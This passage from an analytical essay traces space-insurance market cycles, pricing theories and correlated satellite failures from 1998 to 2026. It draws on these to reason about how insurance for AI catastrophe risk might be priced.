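Satellites already in orbit caused 69% of the losses in 1998, although underwriters had expected to lose money on launches. In May the Galaxy IV satellite failed and cut off 90% of the pagers in the United States for a weekend. Of the 86 satellites that Motorola had launched for its Iridium telephone network, 12 failed, and eight of those led to claims totalling $236.4 million. One London underwriter told FlightGlobal he felt "conned", because Motorola had not led him to expect so many failures. In September, 12 Globalstar satellites were also lost when the launch of a Ukrainian-built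 Zenit rocket failed.

The five-year policies now hurt insurers. Ikin writes in *Insurance Rates Change Industry Dynamics* that some satellites failed several years into service, after underwriters had already committed to insuring many others that might have the same problems.

Prices didn't rise at once. Early in 1999 Giovanni Gobbo, who ran the space department at the Italian insurer Generali, saw no need yet to raise premiums. Generali had recently been willing to risk $120 million on a single launch, more than any other insurer. By August, Gould and Linden report, estimated claims for 1998 and 1999 together exceeded $2.25 billion, while premiums totaled $1.37 billion. They expected rates to take more than a year to rise, because insurers had already committed to many launches.

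In 2001, solar panel failures on PanAmSat and Arabsat satellites cost insurers $253 million and $173 million, and two failed launches cost another $225 million. The attacks of 11 September then cost the insurance industry as a whole between $40 billion and $70 billion. Space insurance suffered more than most lines because it draws on the same pool of capital as aviation insurance. An insurer selling AI catastrophe cover would also share capital with other businesses, and might have to cut back after a disaster unrelated to AI.

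The FAA's 2002 review records how far the market had moved:

- **Rates.** Cover for launch and the first year in orbit averaged about 15% in 2001, up from about 7%.
- **Capacity.** The stated figure for the whole market fell from $1.3 billion in 1999 to $840 million in 2002. Insurers would really put up only $500 million to $550 million for a launch and first year, and $300 million to $350 million for a satellite already in orbit.
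- **Length of cover.** At competitive prices, owners could insure a satellite for no more than one year after launch, down from five.
- **Terms.** Policies now commonly excluded terrorism and generic defects (faults shared by every satellite of one design). Deductibles, the part of a loss that stays with the customer, were higher, and underwriters examined the hardware more strictly.

Some customers looked for alternatives to expensive insurance. An executive at the satellite broadcaster EchoStar estimated that insuring one launch cost as much as launching an equivalent backup satellite, and the company considered keeping a spare in orbit instead. Arianespace, which launches the Ariane rockets, set up a division to insure its own launches when insurers offered too little coverage.

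In March 2003 underwriters were still raising prices and insisting on broad exclusions, and more insurers had left, according to Via Satellite's *Rising Insurance Rates Inflict Pain* (2003). A year or so later Ikin put capacity at around $500 million, and some observers thought the usable amount was closer to $300 million, about the value of one large satellite. Many underwriters also refused to commit more than 12 months before a launch, which caused trouble for operators who borrowed to buy their satellites, because lenders wanted insurance in place about two years ahead.

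### More satellites for less premium

Rates then gradually fell again. SpaceNews reported that, sometime in the following years, brokers at Marsh quoted 8% to 9% for a standard $250 million launch and satellite, even though insurers had been paying large claims for disasters elsewhere. By 2015 the typical rate was 6% to 7%, about the same as the 1990s low.

Insurers lost money in 2013, and their profits in 2014 didn't make up for it. In May 2015 the loss of a Mexican satellite cost them $390 million, according to Advanced Television's *Space insurers have bad year* (2015).

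Market premium fell by more than 50% between 2012 and 2018, even as insurers took on more risk in some areas. The number of insured satellites in low Earth orbit, a few hundred to about 2,000 km up, tripled between 2011 and 2018, and in-orbit cover grew from $1 billion to more than $5 billion, according to Swiss Re figures in *Space Invaders* (Ewell, 2020). SpaceNews (2019), using figures from the data firm Seradata, reported 2018 claims of $596.9 million against premiums of $458 million, a loss ratio of 130%.

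In July 2019 a European Vega rocket failed and destroyed Falcon Eye 1, a military reconnaissance satellite for the United Arab Emirates. The claim was $414.7 million, nearly a whole year's premium. On 31 July the reinsurer Swiss Re announced that it would stop insuring space risks, blaming "unsustainable premium rates" and several years of bad results. It had provided only about 5% of launch capacity. AIG also left the market in 2020. Jeff Poliseno, who ran the broker Aon's space business, told Ewell that the market had been "turned on its head" within months.

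Rates spiked after 2019 but had fallen back by September 2022, according to Seradata's *More space insurers head for the exit* (2022). Insurers had made a profit in 2021, and they wanted to replace the Russian premiums they had lost after the invasion of Ukraine. The German insurer Allianz, which had put up to $15 million on each risk, also left the market in 2022. So did Aspen Re of Bermuda, which had offered $20 million to $25 million, though its main worry was probably aircraft that Russia had confiscated from their owners. Market capacity was about $650 million to $700 million.

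So when the next losses came, cover was cheap again and several of the most experienced insurers had already gone.

### The claims of 2023 and 2024

In February 2024 Advanced Television's *Space insurance market facing challenges* (2024) listed the claims for the previous year:

| Satellite | Claim |
|---|---|
| O3b mPOWER (four satellites) | $470 million |
| ViaSat-3 F1 | $421 million |
| Inmarsat-6 F2 | $350 million |
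| Arcturus (Aurora 4A) | $40 million |
| Azersky (SPOT-7) | $30 million |

The losses add up to about $1.3 billion. More than 85% of that came from faults that appeared after the satellite had separated from its rocket. The main antenna of ViaSat-3 F1 failed in April 2023, and Inmarsat-6 F2 had a fault in its power system.

*Launch plus 1 satellite insurance*, by the law firm Taylor Wessing, gives a much higher figure for ViaSat-3 F1, $770 million, probably because somebody added two claims together. Canadian Underwriter's *Space jam* (2025) lists $421 million for ViaSat-3 F1 and $349 million for Inmarsat-6 F2, which add up to exactly $770 million. Both satellites belonged to Viasat, which bought Inmarsat in 2023. The correct figure for ViaSat-3 F1 is $421 million.

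Insurers received more claims in 2024. By the end of the year, claims over 18 months had reached about $2 billion, according to Gallagher's *Space Market Update Q4 2024* (2025). Yearly premiums were only $500 million to $550 million.

By January 2026, claims for the two years had fallen from $1.9 billion to $1.5 billion, according to Gallagher's *Space market update Q4 2025* (2026). Some damaged satellites were in better shape than their owners had feared, and insurers negotiated settlements on others. The revision lowers the two-year loss ratio from about 180% to about 140%. Insurers had set their new prices when the total still stood at $1.9 billion.

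Sources disagree about the size of the 2023 losses. Taylor Wessing puts them at about twice the year's premiums, while Aon, cited in SpaceNews' *GEO cancellations complicate space insurance recovery* (2026), puts them at about three times. Aon also counts 2024 as a profit of nearly $390 million, which implies at most about $160 million of claims that year. It seems to have assigned almost all of the two-year total to 2023, which fits its ratio, since $1.5 billion in losses is three times $500 million in premiums. Insurers would not have called 2024 a good year at the time. Gallagher described their mood that winter as one of survival.

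In early 2024 insurers were expected to raise premiums by 115% to 135%, and in some cases by 160%. The actual increases ranged from 50% to 150%, according to Insurance Insider's *SpainSat loss jolts space insurance market after brief return to profit* (2026). By late 2025 rates had reached levels last seen in the early 2000s. Some buyers reduced the amount of their cover.

Brit, Hiscox, Volante and Canopius left the space insurance market during 2023 and 2024. Canopius's exit mattered most, because by its own account it had led the largest group of Lloyd's insurers in that market, as InsurTech Insights' *Canopius Ceases Writing Space Coverage* reported. The two heads of its space team also left. Reed Smith's *Out of this world*, another law firm's guide, dates Canopius's exit to September 2023 and Brit's to that November. But the trade magazine Insurance Post published Curtis (2024), *Canopius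 exits space insurance market*, on 30 September 2024, so Reed Smith's date for Canopius is probably a year too early. It is less clear whether Munich Re left. Gallagher lists its Lloyd's operation, Munich Re Syndicates, among the departures, while Insurance Insider says only that Munich Re reduced its space business.

### SpainSat NG-2 and the year since

Insurers did well for most of 2025. Premiums came in as launches insured at the new, higher prices took place, and there were hardly any claims. On 8 January 2026 Gallagher still expected a net profit of about $500 million for 2025. It named SpainSat NG-2 among the launches that had brought in income, and warned that several expensive satellites had yet to finish their tests.

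SpainSat NG-2 was one of them, and underwriters had already received the notice of 26 December. The satellite was insured for €352 million ($405 million). If a claim of that size raised the year's loss ratio from 15% to 75%, premiums were about $675 million, close to Aon's estimate of $650 million. The claim cut what insurers had left, before expenses, from more than $550 million to about $170 million.

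Insurance Insider dates the loss to early January. The difference is only a week or so, but it determines which year the loss belongs to. Insurers and their reinsurers had agreed their 2026 commitments just before the notice arrived, so the loss came too late to shrink capacity for the year. Gallagher counted about $100 million more capacity than a year earlier, an increase of over 15%.

Sources disagree about how the SpainSat loss affected prices. In March, Insurance Insider's contacts said that it had abruptly ended a decline in rates and pushed them back up. In April, Gallagher called the effect "muted" and said that reductions were still available on the best satellites in orbit. As a broker, Gallagher has a reason to tell customers that prices are falling, but the events of the following months fit its account better. In July, Gallagher reported growing competition to insure established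 designs and said it could lower rates in the second half of the year. Some underwriters who had avoided new technology were now looking to insure it. The only significant new claim was about $30 million for BlueBird 7, a satellite that AST SpaceMobile lost in a failed Blue Origin launch in April.

Four new names have entered the market, and most of the people behind them are not new. The former Hiscox team now trades as Phemis and the former Volante team as AESIR. Hive hired Jack Kenneally from another underwriting firm. WhiteCap, which announced in June 2026 that it would insure space risks, has Tim Wright, who had moved from underwriting to broking at Gallagher in 2022. Together the entrants helped add more than $70 million of capacity in 2026. HDI Global, a German insurer, left on 19 May, and Gallagher expected no significant effect on prices or supply. (For one spacecraft in an ideal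 case, the insurer Relm's head of space puts capacity at $500 million to $600 million, in Insurance Business' *Space insurance is moving beyond the single satellite model*.)

Insurers are now short of customers. Gallagher expects premiums to fall significantly in 2026 because few large GEO satellites are due for launch. In April the French operator Eutelsat cancelled a GEO satellite it had ordered in 2022, and in May SES of Luxembourg disclosed that it no longer needed two others. If insured for about $300 million each at a 10% rate, the three would have brought in about $90 million in premiums. Most growth is in large constellations of small satellites, whose owners seldom buy cover. SpaceX insures none of its own, and one insurer told Carrier Management (2023) that "a lot of premium is missing" as a result. Aon expects the number of insured launches to pick up in 2027 and 2028.

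In May 2026, SES was still struggling with its claim for the O3b mPOWER satellites, one of the 2023 losses, according to de Selding in *SES cancels 2 software-defined GEO satellites in synergy move*.

### Five cycles compared

A market with yearly premiums of about $550 million could absorb $1.5 billion in claims because space insurance is usually a small part of a much larger insurer's business. When the space business loses money, the insurer can pay claims from its other premiums and investments, and managers then decide whether to stay in the market. The $10 billion AI policy from the previous section would strain that arrangement far more, since one claim would be nearly seven times the final claims total for 2023 and 2024.

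The table leaves out SpainSat NG-2 because insurers still made a profit that year and the loss doesn't seem to have changed the market's direction. Recovery is hard to date, and no single measure covers all five cycles. The last column gives the time to recovery, counted from the first heavy losses, with the evidence for each figure.

| Cycle | Trigger | Loss | Exits | Rate change | Years to recovery |
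|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1979–1981 | Satcom 3 | $77 million | Some underwriters | 6% (1977) to quotes of 30%, then about 12% by 1981 | None before the losses of 1984 |
| 1984–1991 | Seven satellites in 19 months | Over $500 million | INTEC stopped covering launches | About 12% (1981) to over 30% | 7 (insurers had earned back their losses by 1991) |
| 1998–2004 | Failures in orbit, then 11 September | Over $2.25 billion in 1998–99, on $1.37 billion of premiums | Several insurers; stated capacity down 35% | About 7% to 15% | At least 6 (capacity still low in 2004) |
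| 2018–2022 | A poor 2018, then Falcon Eye 1 | $597 million in 2018; $415 million for Falcon Eye 1 | Swiss Re and AIG, later Aspen Re and Allianz | A spike after 2019, gone by late 2022 | 3 (profit in 2021) |
| 2023–2025 | ViaSat-3 F1, Inmarsat-6 F2, O3b mPOWER | $1.9 billion, later $1.5 billion | Brit, Hiscox, Volante, Canopius, Munich Re Syndicates | Up 50% to 150% | 1 by Aon's count, 2 by Gallagher's |

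## Whether space premiums follow the risk or the last loss

Insuring a satellite for its launch and first year in orbit cost about 7% of the sum insured in 1999, 15% in 2001 and around 20% in 2004. *The Satellite Insurance Market as a Part of the Insurance Market* (Manikowski, 2004) gives the last figure. Insurers may have underestimated the danger and corrected their prices after the failures of 1998 to 2001. Alternatively, the danger may hardly have changed, but the failures and the attacks of 11 September may have taken money out of the market, allowing the remaining insurers to charge more because customers had fewer of them to choose from.

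Trout and others hope that insurance premiums would reflect how risky an AI developer's work is. But if premiums follow the last loss, they mostly reflect how much capital insurers have to spare.

### How a loss raises the price of the next policy

Economists call the second reading the capacity-constraint theory. Its main sources are Gron's *Capacity Constraints and Cycles in Property-Casualty Insurance Markets* (1994) and Winter's *The Dynamics of Competitive Insurance Markets* (1994).

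An insurer's capital limits how much cover it can sell, because regulators and customers won't accept much risk that it will go bankrupt. A large loss uses up some of its capital, and raising more from investors is expensive. Gron and Lucas (1998), in *External Financing and Insurance Cycles*, cite an estimate that an industrial company's share price falls 2% to 3% when it announces a share issue, which costs existing shareholders about a fifth of the cash raised. So the insurer sells less cover and rebuilds its capital from profits. Other insurers hit by the same loss do the same, customers compete for the remaining cover, and the price rises above what the expected claims would justify. After some profitable years capital is plentiful again, and insurers cut prices to put it to use.

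If this is right, the gap between premiums and expected claims should be widest when capital is scarcest. Gron (1994), in *Evidence of Capacity Constraints in Insurance Markets*, found support for this in American property and casualty insurance from 1949 to 1990. Choi, Hardigree and Thistle (2002), in *The Property/Liability Insurance Cycle*, compared six pricing models on data from 1935 to 1997 and found that only the capacity constraint model and an actuarial model fitted.

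The theory does worse on liability insurance, which is closer to AI catastrophe cover. In *Price, Financial Quality, and Capital Flows in Insurance Markets*, Cummins and Danzon (1997) note that Winter's results fit the cycles before 1980 but not the American liability crisis of the mid-1980s, when general liability premiums grew by more than 70% a year for two years. Gron's results hold for short-tail lines, where insurers pay nearly all claims within about two years, but not for long-tail lines such as liability. Cummins and Danzon found that markups over expected claims were only slightly above normal during the crisis. They attribute most of the jump in premiums to higher expected claims, a recovery from unusually low markups and changes in interest rates. This mostly fits the first reading, that insurers raised prices because they expected to pay more.

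Satellite cover is short-tail, and the FAA used the capacity-constraint theory to explain its pricing in 2002, after consulting Gron. Its charts for 1987 to 2002 show rates falling as capacity grew and rising as it shrank. But space insurers are mostly small departments of large companies, and losing one satellite barely reduces the parent company's capital. Capacity is limited instead by the amount that managers and reinsurers let the space department put at risk. Manikowski, drawing on a US Senate report from 1988, writes that rates for every type of satellite cover had risen regardless of their loss ratios, because the same few insurers sold all of them and paid every claim from the same small pool.

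A recent loss doesn't always raise prices. Around the start of 2008, underwriters expected rates and capacity to stay the same despite a string of failures, including that of the Rascom-QAF-1 satellite, according to Aviation Week's *Insurance Costs Not Likely To Rise Despite Satellite Losses*. Claims had slightly exceeded premiums in 2007, but capacity was still over $600 million in September 2008, and rates were under pressure to fall. This counts against the idea that the latest loss sets the price, and it fits the capital theory well. The loss of SpainSat NG-2 is less clear, because Gallagher and Insurance Insider disagree about whether it pushed rates back up.

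### Delay, competition and the most optimistic bidder

Slow information could produce a cycle without any shortage of capital. *Underwriting Apophenia and Cryptids* (Boyer and Owadally, 2015) describes two ways this could happen. In one, insurers price sensibly, but regulation and accounting delay the effect on premiums and reported profits. In the other, insurers extrapolate from past claims and so keep overshooting. Space insurers faced the worst delays under the five-year policies of the late 1990s.

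Insurers also compete for income. They collect premiums before they pay claims, so an insurer that is short of cash or losing customers has a reason to sell too cheaply. Advanced Television's *Satellite insurance* (July 2019) described insurers competing for a shrinking number of valuable satellites. The whole market's yearly premiums were by then too small to cover the loss of one Ariane 5 carrying two large satellites.

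The third explanation is the winner's curse, the tendency of the lowest bid to come from an insurer that has underestimated the risk. British actuaries simulated this for the GIRO Working Party's *Winner's Curse* (2009). Each insurer tries to charge 100 for a risk with expected claims of 70, but its estimates have a standard deviation of about 10%. A single insurer has a loss ratio of 70%. With two bidders the average winning price is 94, and with ten it is 85, which raises the loss ratio to 83% even though no insurer has become more optimistic or changed its methods.

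Space insurance needs more than one winner, because no insurer takes a whole satellite. Suppose that the broker needs five insurers to fill a policy, accepts the five lowest bids, and pays all five the highest rate among them. With the same spread of estimates, the price depends on how many insurers are bidding:

| Insurers bidding | Average price | Expected loss ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 112 | 63% |
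| 10 | 99 | 71% |
| 20 | 93 | 76% |

A broker with only five insurers left needs even the most pessimistic one, who sets the price for everybody, while a broker with twenty can leave the pessimists out. So a change in capacity can move prices by a sixth even if insurers don't consider their own capital and nobody learns anything new about the satellite.

Harrington and Danzon (1994), in *Price Cutting in Liability Insurance Markets*, tested whether the winner's curse explained low prices among American liability insurers from 1980 to 1982, just before the crisis. If ignorance caused the low prices, inexperienced insurers should have grown faster and later had to raise their estimates of claims by more, but in general they didn't. Insurers that passed more of their liabilities to reinsurers did both, which Harrington and Danzon take as a sign that they were hiding deliberate underpricing.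 An owner with little to lose in a bankruptcy can gamble on cheap policies. Mutual insurers, which belong to their policyholders, generally grew more slowly and made smaller corrections to their estimates.

### Satellite rates from 1968 to 2010

Most studies of the cycle use loss ratios, which don't show whether a hard market means more expensive cover or less of it. *The Satellite Insurance Market and Underwriting Cycles* (Manikowski and Weiss, 2013) separates price from capacity, using yearly figures from 1968 to 2010, almost the whole history of the market. It finds cycles in the lowest and average rates each year and in the capacity on offer, but none in the loss ratio. Its regressions on rates and capacity support both the capacity constraint theory and the theory that insurers price rationally but institutions cause delays.

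If prices rise and fall while the danger stays the same, loss ratios should be low when rates are high, so they should move in cycles too. If prices follow the danger, loss ratios should stay level apart from luck. Taken at face value, the missing cycle in the loss ratio suggests that prices follow the danger. But luck affects a space insurer's results so much that it could easily hide a cycle. An insurer that expects three big claims a year will typically have a loss ratio more than 50 percentage points above or below its average.

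Cycles may also be easier to find than they should be. The usual test fits a series with the equation

qₜ = μ + φ₁qₜ₋₁ + φ₂qₜ₋₂ + noise

where q is the loss ratio or a similar measure and the two φs say how much this year depends on the last two. The fitted equation implies a cycle whenever φ₁² + 4φ₂ is negative. Boyer, Jacquier and Van Norden (2012), in *Are Underwriting Cycles Real and Forecastable?*, showed that if you know nothing about φ₁ and φ₂ except that the series doesn't drift away for ever, the probability of a "cycle" is already two-thirds. Published studies had found cycles in 80 of 134 series, or 60%. Boyer and Owadally later pooled nearly 200 series and concluded that the data are too short to show either that regular cycles exist or that they don't.

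The same caution applies to satellite insurance, because the Manikowski and Weiss data contain only 43 yearly observations. The rate peaks described in the previous section came around 1980, 1986, 2003, 2021 and 2025, roughly 4 to 18 years apart, which is too irregular to plan around. But the swings are real, and for judging prices, it matters more whether they match the risk than whether they are regular.

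### Do proven rockets pay less than new ones?

One way to test whether premiums follow risk is to compare different risks insured at the same time. In September 2008, underwriters and brokers told Space.com that they tried to charge less for reliable designs but could do so only up to a point (*Satellite Insurance Rates Driven by Capacity, Not Track Record*). The most reliable hardware in effect subsidised the rest. Matthieu Caillat, who ran space underwriting at the insurer Axa, called market capacity "the main driver" of rates.

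Arianespace, which had just launched its 27th successful Ariane 5 in a row, supplied the figures. Over five years, insurers had charged nearly $3.5 billion in premiums to cover $20.7 billion of launches and first years in orbit. Ariane launches made up $6.4 billion of the cover and $935 million of the premiums. Ariane customers paid 14.6% of the insured amount, while customers of other launchers paid about 17.8%.

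We can roughly check whether that discount was large enough. Insurers had paid $835 million for failed launches in those years, presumably all for other rockets, since Ariane had a run of successes. That is 5.8% of the sums insured on those rockets. For Ariane, giving the historical 7% failure rate the weight of ten flights, as before, and adding 27 successes yields an estimate of 1.9%. Gould and Linden's figures add almost 3 percentage points for failures in the first year.

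| | Ariane | Other rockets |
|---|---|---|
| Rate paid | 14.6% | 17.8% |
| Launch losses | 1.9% | 5.8% |
| First-year losses | 2.8% | 2.7% |
| What is left | 9.9% | 9.3% |

The estimate for other rockets depends on a handful of failures and could easily be off by a third. Still, the pattern fits the premium formula in the second section, which adds about the same capital charge to every customer's expected claims. The discount was about right in percentage points, but Ariane customers paid three times their expected claims while other customers paid twice theirs, which is what the underwriters meant by a subsidy. Part of Ariane's charge may also reflect the practice of launching two satellites at once, since one insurer said it would be hard to find more than $450 million of cover for any launch.

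Space insurers also sell more cover for proven rockets than for new ones. In 2021, about $600 million of cover was available for a highly reliable launch, while owners of new technology found it extremely hard to get the limits they needed at a competitive price, according to Commercial Risk's *Satellite insurance sees rates soar as losses grow* (2021). This difference shrinks in soft markets, as insurers' renewed interest in untried technology in 2026 showed.

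### Did satellites become safer after 2012?

The other test is to track one market over time. Christopher Kunstadter of the insurer AXA XL told Commercial Risk that yearly premiums were between about $750 million and $1 billion from 2002 to 2012, and had fallen to about $450 million by 2020. If prices followed the risk, failures should have become much rarer.

Much of the fall in premiums came from owners launching fewer large satellites and often leaving small ones uninsured, a habit AXA XL's *Adapting to a New Era* notes. But rates fell too, to 6% or 7% by 2015. The best test of whether risk also fell would be the yearly failure rate of insured satellites, weighted by value. Claims are a cruder guide because they also depend on how much is insured, but they don't suggest a big improvement. They came to $373 million in 2010, on premiums of $884 million, and Connectivity Business News expected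 about $625 million for 2011, on premiums of up to $800 million. In 2018 they were $597 million on premiums of $458 million. The 2019 Vega failure alone cost over $400 million, and by early November 2021 the year's claims stood at $345 million on premiums of $385 million. In the years with the best data, claims stayed around $500 million while premiums nearly halved.

Insurers did have a reason to cut prices. Poliseno of Aon counted ten profitable years in a row from 2008 to 2017, though Advanced Television had reported a loss for 2013. An insurer that learned from experience would lower its estimate of the risk after such a decade. When the losses came, some rates at least tripled within about two years, but satellites can't have become three times as dangerous in that time. Kunstadter said the business "is profitable if priced correctly, but it hasn't been priced correctly".

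The years before 2012 show a similar mismatch. In 1999 insurers charged about 7% for risks with expected claims of nearly 10%. Between 2003 and 2008 they charged about 17%, while claims were probably around 7%. Premiums therefore rose from about 0.7 times claims to about 2.5 times. Some of that increase reflects luck in the later period, and changes in the hardware can't easily explain all of it.

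### Forty-three losses

An insurer trying to charge the right price would have trouble telling whether it had. Suppose it should expect three large claims a year, all of similar size, but collects only enough to pay for 2.1, so its price is 30% too low. If claims arrive independently, the yearly number has a standard deviation of √3, or about 1.7. In 42% of years, the insurer will have two or fewer claims and look profitable.

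Averaging over n years reduces the standard deviation to √(3/n). To conclude at the usual 5% level that the price is too low, the insurer needs the average to exceed 2.1 by 1.96 standard deviations. The real shortfall is 0.9 claims a year, so

n = 3 × (1.96 / 0.9)² ≈ 14 years

Even then, the odds of detecting the error are only fifty-fifty, because half the time the insurer will have had better luck than average. Raising the odds to 80% takes 29 years. A less strict test could shorten the wait to between 7 and 10 years, but claims of unequal size would lengthen it. The market can also change during the wait. Results collected from 2012 to 2026 would start when the market was full of large GEO satellites and end when customers were ordering about six a year. According to Manikowski, some insurers believe they would need perhaps 600 launches of each type of rocket to measure the risk accurately.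 At a failure rate of 7%, even 600 launches would leave an uncertainty of about two percentage points either way.

The calculation depends on the number of losses, which is about 43 over 14 years at three a year. An insurer that pays 43 claims a month for faulty chatbots could check its price every month, but an insurer covering an AI catastrophe expected once a century would need 4,300 years to make the same check.

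### What each reading implies for AI cover

If insurers learn from losses, prices for ordinary AI errors should stabilize fairly quickly, and a jump after a large claim would be a warning to take seriously. With catastrophes, insurers would learn only after the disaster, and one event would give them little information about the next.

If prices follow capital, premiums could fall while AI systems became more dangerous, because insurers had money to place. They could also jump after a hurricane depleted insurers' capital. A government would then be wrong to treat falling premiums as evidence of safer AI, and a careful developer would pay higher premiums after other companies' accidents.

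A defender of private insurance can reply that the ranking of prices matters more than their level. Ariane customers paid less than others throughout, and a regulator could compare what two AI developers pay in the same year and ignore the trend. Insurers also paid claims on policies they had sold too cheaply, including $1.5 billion for 2023 and 2024. This is a good reply for space, but it depends on insurers having something like 27 successful launches to rank by, and other lines of business that can carry the losses. A correct ranking also doesn't help if premiums are so low overall that insurers leave after the first claim, or so high that developers won't buy.

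Liability claims add a delay that satellite insurers seldom face. Cummins and Danzon put the average time to payment in liability insurance at about five years. An AI insurer could renew a policy several times, covering several generations of models, before it had paid half the claims from the first term.

The winner's curse would also be worse, because estimates of AI risk vary far more than 10%. If the ten insurers' estimates in the actuaries' simulation varied by 30% instead, the average winning price would fall from 85 to 54, and an insurer aiming for a 70% loss ratio would end up at about 130%. Trout's proposal that developers jointly own their insurer would remove the auction and create a mutual, a type of insurer that Harrington and Danzon found less prone to cutting its prices.

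## Losses that strike many policies at once

An insurer that sells many policies can predict its total claims better than it can predict any single claim, provided the claims are independent. Most of the calculations so far, including the capital needed for thirty launches, assume this. If one fault can destroy a dozen satellites, selling more policies does little to make total claims more predictable.

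### The floor under a pool

Take n policies with the same average claim and the same variance σ², which measures how far a year's claim tends to stray from the average. Let ρ be the correlation between any two of them, so that ρ is 0 if their losses are unrelated and 1 if they always happen together. The variance of the average loss per policy is then

σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

The second term shrinks as the insurer sells more policies, but the first doesn't. If ρ is zero, the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) with 100 policies is a tenth of what it is with one, and with 10,000 policies it is a hundredth. If ρ is 0.04, it never falls below a fifth, however many policies the insurer sells, because √0.04 is 0.2.

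Suppose insurers cover 100 satellites for $200 million each, and each satellite has a 1% chance of a total loss in any year. Expected claims are $200 million a year. If the failures are independent, five or more satellites fail in about one year in 300. Now suppose 20 of the satellites share a design, and their 1% risk comes entirely from one hidden defect that would destroy all 20. Each satellite is as likely to fail as before, but in about one year in 100 the insurers owe at least $4 billion.

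| | All 100 independent | 20 share one defect |
|---|---|---|
| Expected claims per year | $200 million | $200 million |
| Standard deviation | $199 million | $436 million |
| Years with five or more losses | 1 in 300 | 1 in 90 |
| Money needed to pay in full in 199 years out of 200 | $800 million | $4.2 billion |

Most satellites in the second portfolio still fail independently. Only 190 of the 4,950 pairs are linked, which makes the average correlation about 0.04. Even that small correlation means the 100 satellites spread risk only as well as 21 unrelated ones would. A year with $4 billion in losses would use up nearly seven years of premiums at the space market's present size.

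The defect is also hard to find in the claims record. In 99 years out of 100 the 20 satellites cost insurers nothing, and average claims are $160 million instead of $200 million. An underwriter who worked for 50 years would have a 60% chance of never seeing the bad year. Meanwhile, prices would look too high from the record, and competitors would probably cut them.

### Tin whiskers

The American manufacturer Hughes, whose satellite business Boeing later bought, built its 601 satellites with two control processors, one of them a backup. A satellite that lost both was useless. The processors contained relays (electrical switches) plated with pure tin, which can grow tiny crystals called whiskers. A whisker that reaches from a relay's terminal to its case causes a short circuit.

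NASA's *Whisker Failures* lists eight 601s that lost processors this way between 1998 and 2006. Four lost both processors, including Galaxy IV, the satellite whose failure cut off the pagers, though its first processor had failed for some other reason. The other four kept working on one. The backup had the same tin-plated relays as the main processor, so it gave less protection than a backup with a different design would have. The same defect could disable both processors in a satellite, just as it could disable many insured satellites.

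Late in 2000, Tim Furniss of the magazine Flight International reported that 19 more 601 satellites launched before 1997 might have the same weakness, in addition to five that had already lost a processor. About two dozen satellites seem to have carried the flaw, which disabled four of them.

That is milder than the worked example, in which a defect destroys every satellite that has it. But a flaw that destroys only some of the satellites still correlates the losses, because nobody knows in advance whether the design has it. Suppose there is a 3% chance each year that a flaw appears in the 20 satellites, and that it then destroys each one with a probability of one in three. Each satellite still has a 1% chance of being destroyed that year. The bad year now comes about once in 33 years and costs about $1.3 billion on average.

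The whisker failures also came slowly. Galaxy IV failed in May 1998, and the last of the four, Galaxy IIIR, failed in January 2006. Insurers who renewed their policies every year had time to exclude the known fault, while those with five-year policies did not. There seems to be no published total for the whisker claims. The consultancy Futron's *Satellite Insurance Rates On the Rise* (2002) reports a high claims total for the 601 between 1996 and April 2002, which it attributes partly to there being more 601s in orbit than any other model it compared.

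Futron also gives some reasons why such faults became more common. Manufacturers had moved to standard product lines and shorter production schedules, which left less time for testing. The average payload power of a new communications satellite rose from 2.3 kW in 1996 to 6.3 kW in 2001, and the satellites that had faults were on average more powerful than the rest. Building many copies of the same satellite makes each one cheaper and, once the first few have flown, usually more reliable, but it also puts any design mistake into all of them.

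### Fogged mirrors

Hughes designed the next model, the 702, with angled reflector panels along both sides of its solar arrays to concentrate sunlight on the cells. In orbit the reflectors appear to have fogged over, possibly because of gases the satellite gave off, and the power began to fall. Furniss reported in 2003 that power would eventually drop from 18 kW to 12 kW.

The first six 702s all had the problem. PanAmSat and XM Satellite Radio owned two each, and Thuraya and Telesat Canada owned one each. An insurer that had spread its business across these four customers would have been exposed to the same defect through all of them. Ground tests had not revealed the defect, since they can't fully reproduce conditions in space. According to Furniss, six of the 14 claims and expected claims for 2001 were probably due to the 702.

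The estimates of the cost vary a lot:

- Furniss gave a range of $500 million to $1.5 billion in 2002, depending on how many of the satellites counted as total losses.
- Insurance Insider's *London faces $1.6bn space loss* called it potentially the largest loss in the history of satellite cover.
- By 2003 Furniss was writing that insurers had paid out more than $1 billion, although Telesat's claim was still unpaid at the time.
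- Satellite Today's *Boeing Aims To Clear Insurance Cloud* (2004) said only that payouts might end up above $1 billion.

The individual claims suggest a lower figure. PanAmSat and XM together claimed $400 million. Thuraya was expected to seek $371 million, and its insurers paid about $250 million. The total is about $650 million before Telesat, so insurers probably lost no more than about $1 billion. Even so, one design decision cost them more than a typical year's premiums today. The Belgian insurer Aviabel, which had about 5% of the market, stopped insuring space risks in 2002.

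Much of what insurers paid was based on the owners' forecast that the fogging would get worse and make the satellites total losses within a few years. Telesat expected to retire its 702, Anik F1, in 2008, but operated it until November 2024, according to Space Intel Report's *Insurers resist SES's $472 million claim for defects on mPower satellites* (2025). Several of the others also worked for many years on reduced power. Insurers ordinarily face the risk of misjudging one satellite's decline, but here the same forecast applied to six satellites, so the error, like the defect, affected all of them.

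### Power units that switch off

SES launched the first four of its Boeing-built O3b mPOWER satellites in pairs, in December 2022 and April 2023. Their power modules sometimes switch themselves off, which makes the satellites less productive and may shorten their planned 12-year lives. SES claimed $472 million, about 70% of the $674 million for which it had insured the four.

Nobody disputes the fault, but the insurers object that SES calculated its claim by projecting forward the rate at which modules have failed so far. One insurer told Space Intel Report that the policies cover events that have been observed and "don't cover what might happen at some point". When the reporter raised the 702 payments, an insurance official conceded the precedent but thought it was different, because fogging was a steady decline that anyone could expect to continue, whereas SES was assuming that separate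 components would keep failing at a certain rate.

SES's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) says that most of the outside insurers had not formally accepted the claim. SES has been settling with them one at a time and had collected $218 million, or 46% of the amount claimed, by the end of July 2026 (SES 2026). Only about $15 million of that came in the second quarter. SES is the space insurers' largest commercial customer, which gives them a reason to settle.

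SES knowingly launched a third pair with the same fault in November 2023 because it needed six satellites to begin commercial service. It left those two out of the claim. Boeing corrected the fault in the satellites it had not yet delivered and shared the cost of two extra ones. It had similarly removed the reflectors from every later 702. In both cases, Boeing could fix the satellites that were still on the ground.

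### Storms and debris

Satellites can also fail together even when they have no parts in common. A large solar storm hits every satellite in GEO at about the same time with fast particles that wear down solar cells and can disrupt electronics. Storms also heat the upper atmosphere, which thickens the air that low satellites fly through. In February 2022 a storm that was not especially strong brought down up to 40 of the 49 Starlink satellites SpaceX had launched the day before. The satellites were uninsured, so insurers paid nothing.

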